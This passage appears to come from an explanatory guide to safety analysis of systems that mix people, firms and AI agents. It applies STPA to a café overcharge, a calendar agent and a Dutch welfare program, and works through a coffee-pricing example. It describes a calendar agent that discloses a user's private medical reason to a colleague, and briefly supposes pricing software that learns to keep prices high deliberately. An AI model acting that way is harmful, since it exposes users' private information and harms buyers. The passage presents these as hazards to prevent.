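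An analyst can test for shared blind spots before relying on several checkers. For the fraud example, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend giving every agent the same set of payments, including kinds of fraud absent from their training. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but all accept the new ones, they probably share a blind spot.

### People, firms and software in one control structure

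Accidents can also happen when every agent does something different and the actions fit together badly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such cases. It comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and not with a broken part, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains. The method has four steps:

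1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Controllers can be people, programs, departments or government regulations.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too short or too long a time.
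4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, and write a rule that prevents it.

In the overcharged café case, the manager instructs the AI agent, which instructs the card system. The manager hears nothing back until the café's owner phones. The diagram includes both the manager and the software, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which was the real cause. The analyst can also use it to identify two possible rules, that a person must approve large charges and that the agent must report every charge immediately.

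Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. They listed the people affected, asked what each of them values, and turned each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, for example, so a leak of private information is a loss. In their scenario, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

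Doshi and colleagues then derived two rules. Emails must not contain details that are private to somebody other than the recipient, and every change to an event must trigger one email to each person attending. A separate program would check each action against these rules before it happened, so safety would not depend on the agent following them. Automatic checking of a mathematical model of the system quickly found ways to leak private data without the rules, but none with them in the sequences it examined. The researchers had not yet built the checking program, and the guarantee holds only if somebody has correctly marked which information is private.

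This example has only one AI agent. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a more mixed system in a Dutch city, where caseworkers use a program to help decide who can receive welfare benefits. The program applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Eight people from the city government, civil society organisations and the ombudsmen's offices, which handle citizens' complaints, helped the researchers map the system and find hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study did not involve the program's developers or benefit applicants, so the map may have gaps.

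STPA works well for filling in the entries for links and responsibility, but it does not produce probabilities. It is also less useful for rivals such as two coffee sellers, neither of which controls the other. The analyst still has to estimate how each will respond to the other's actions.

### A worked example: the coffee market

The following market and its numbers are invented. A second wholesaler has entered the coffee trade, and both rent the same pricing software from one vendor. Together they sell 8,000 bags a month in the town, half to shopkeepers and half directly to households whose AI agents do the buying. A competition regulator watches prices.

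| | Shopkeepers | Suppliers | Buyers' AI agents | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as | 40 agents | two firms with one pricing rule | 1,000 agents with one buying rule | one agent |
| Kind of entity | people | firms using software | software | organisation |
| Goals | a steady income | profit | the lowest price | competitive prices |
| Decision rule | add 50% to the wholesale price | whatever the rented software recommends | buy from the cheaper supplier | investigate if one supplier's price is far above the other's |
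| Abilities | know local customers | track prices and news | compare prices, but can't negotiate | can demand records and impose fines |
| Speed | weekly orders | minutes | minutes | months |
| Links | buy from both suppliers | same software vendor | same language model | monthly price reports |
| Responsibility | each shopkeeper | each firm, perhaps the vendor too | each household, perhaps the developer too | government and courts |

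The pricing software has no column of its own because the suppliers' column already includes its decisions. The vendor would need a column if the question were whether it might change the software or sell one supplier's data to the other.

Suppose the software has a 10% chance each month of misreading the news and raising a given supplier's price by €1. If this happens to both suppliers, the shopkeepers add their usual 50%, so their customers pay €1.50 more on each of 4,000 bags. The households with AI agents pay €1 more on each of the other 4,000. If nobody buys less coffee, the town loses €10,000. If it happens to only one supplier, all the buyers' agents switch to the other within minutes. The cheaper supplier runs out before the shopkeepers place their weekly orders, and the shortage costs the town €2,000.

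| How the suppliers' errors relate | Both raise prices | Only one does | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision rules | 1% | 18% | €100 + €360 = €460 |
| Half of each supplier's errors are shared | 5.3% | 9.5% | about €530 + €190 = €720 |
| One shared decision rule | 10% | 0% | €1,000 |

When the analyst treats the suppliers as sharing one rule, trouble occurs in 10% of months instead of 19%, but the average loss more than doubles because the trouble is now always the kind that causes large losses. Extra stock would prevent the shortages that cause most of the loss under separate rules, but it is useless under a shared rule, where the town would gain more if one supplier changed its software.

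A shared rule also undermines the regulator, which looks for unjustified increases by comparing the two suppliers. If both make the same mistake, the comparison shows no difference, and the increase looks like the result of higher bean costs. An analyst using STPA would identify this as missing feedback, which the regulator could correct by collecting data on bean costs.

The analyst needs only a rough estimate of how much the suppliers' errors overlap. If p is the chance that both raise their prices by mistake in the same month, the average loss is €400 + €6,000 × p. If different software for one supplier would cost €300 a month and make the errors independent, the change is worthwhile for the town when p is currently above 6%. The analyst could estimate p by running both suppliers' software on the same past news and counting the shared mistakes. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest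 that a second program might not be fully independent, which would make the change worth less.

These figures cover only mistakes. If the software also learned to keep prices high on purpose, the analyst would need another scenario with its own probability and damage.

### When to reclassify

Some events should prompt the analyst to revise the entries at once:

- **An agent gets new software.** The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends testing any updated agent again. Other agents may need testing too, because what worked against the old version may not work against the new one.
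- **An agent gets new tools or more freedom.** *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a rule that safeguards must always match a model's actual abilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, somebody has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.
- **A principal changes.** If the two coffee suppliers merged, the model would have one firm fewer even if every price stayed the same.
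- **A person hands a task to software.** If the shopkeepers let AI agents place their orders, they would react in minutes instead of days, and might all react in the same way.

An analyst often can't see such changes at another company, so has to watch for behaviour that no longer fits the entries. If two suppliers with supposedly separate software start changing their prices in the same minute, they may have begun using the same vendor.

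An entry can also go out of date even when the agent hasn't changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of similar agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens for the same few places, and the old results no longer show how well it will do. They recommend updating the tests to match current conditions and comparing the agent with its earlier behaviour to see whether it has drifted.

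Checking every entry all the time would take too much work, so the analyst should begin with those that could change a decision. In the coffee market, a rise in p from 5% to 7% would justify paying for a second pricing program. The table could list the shopkeepers' goals incorrectly for years without affecting that choice, as long as the shopkeepers kept adding 50%.
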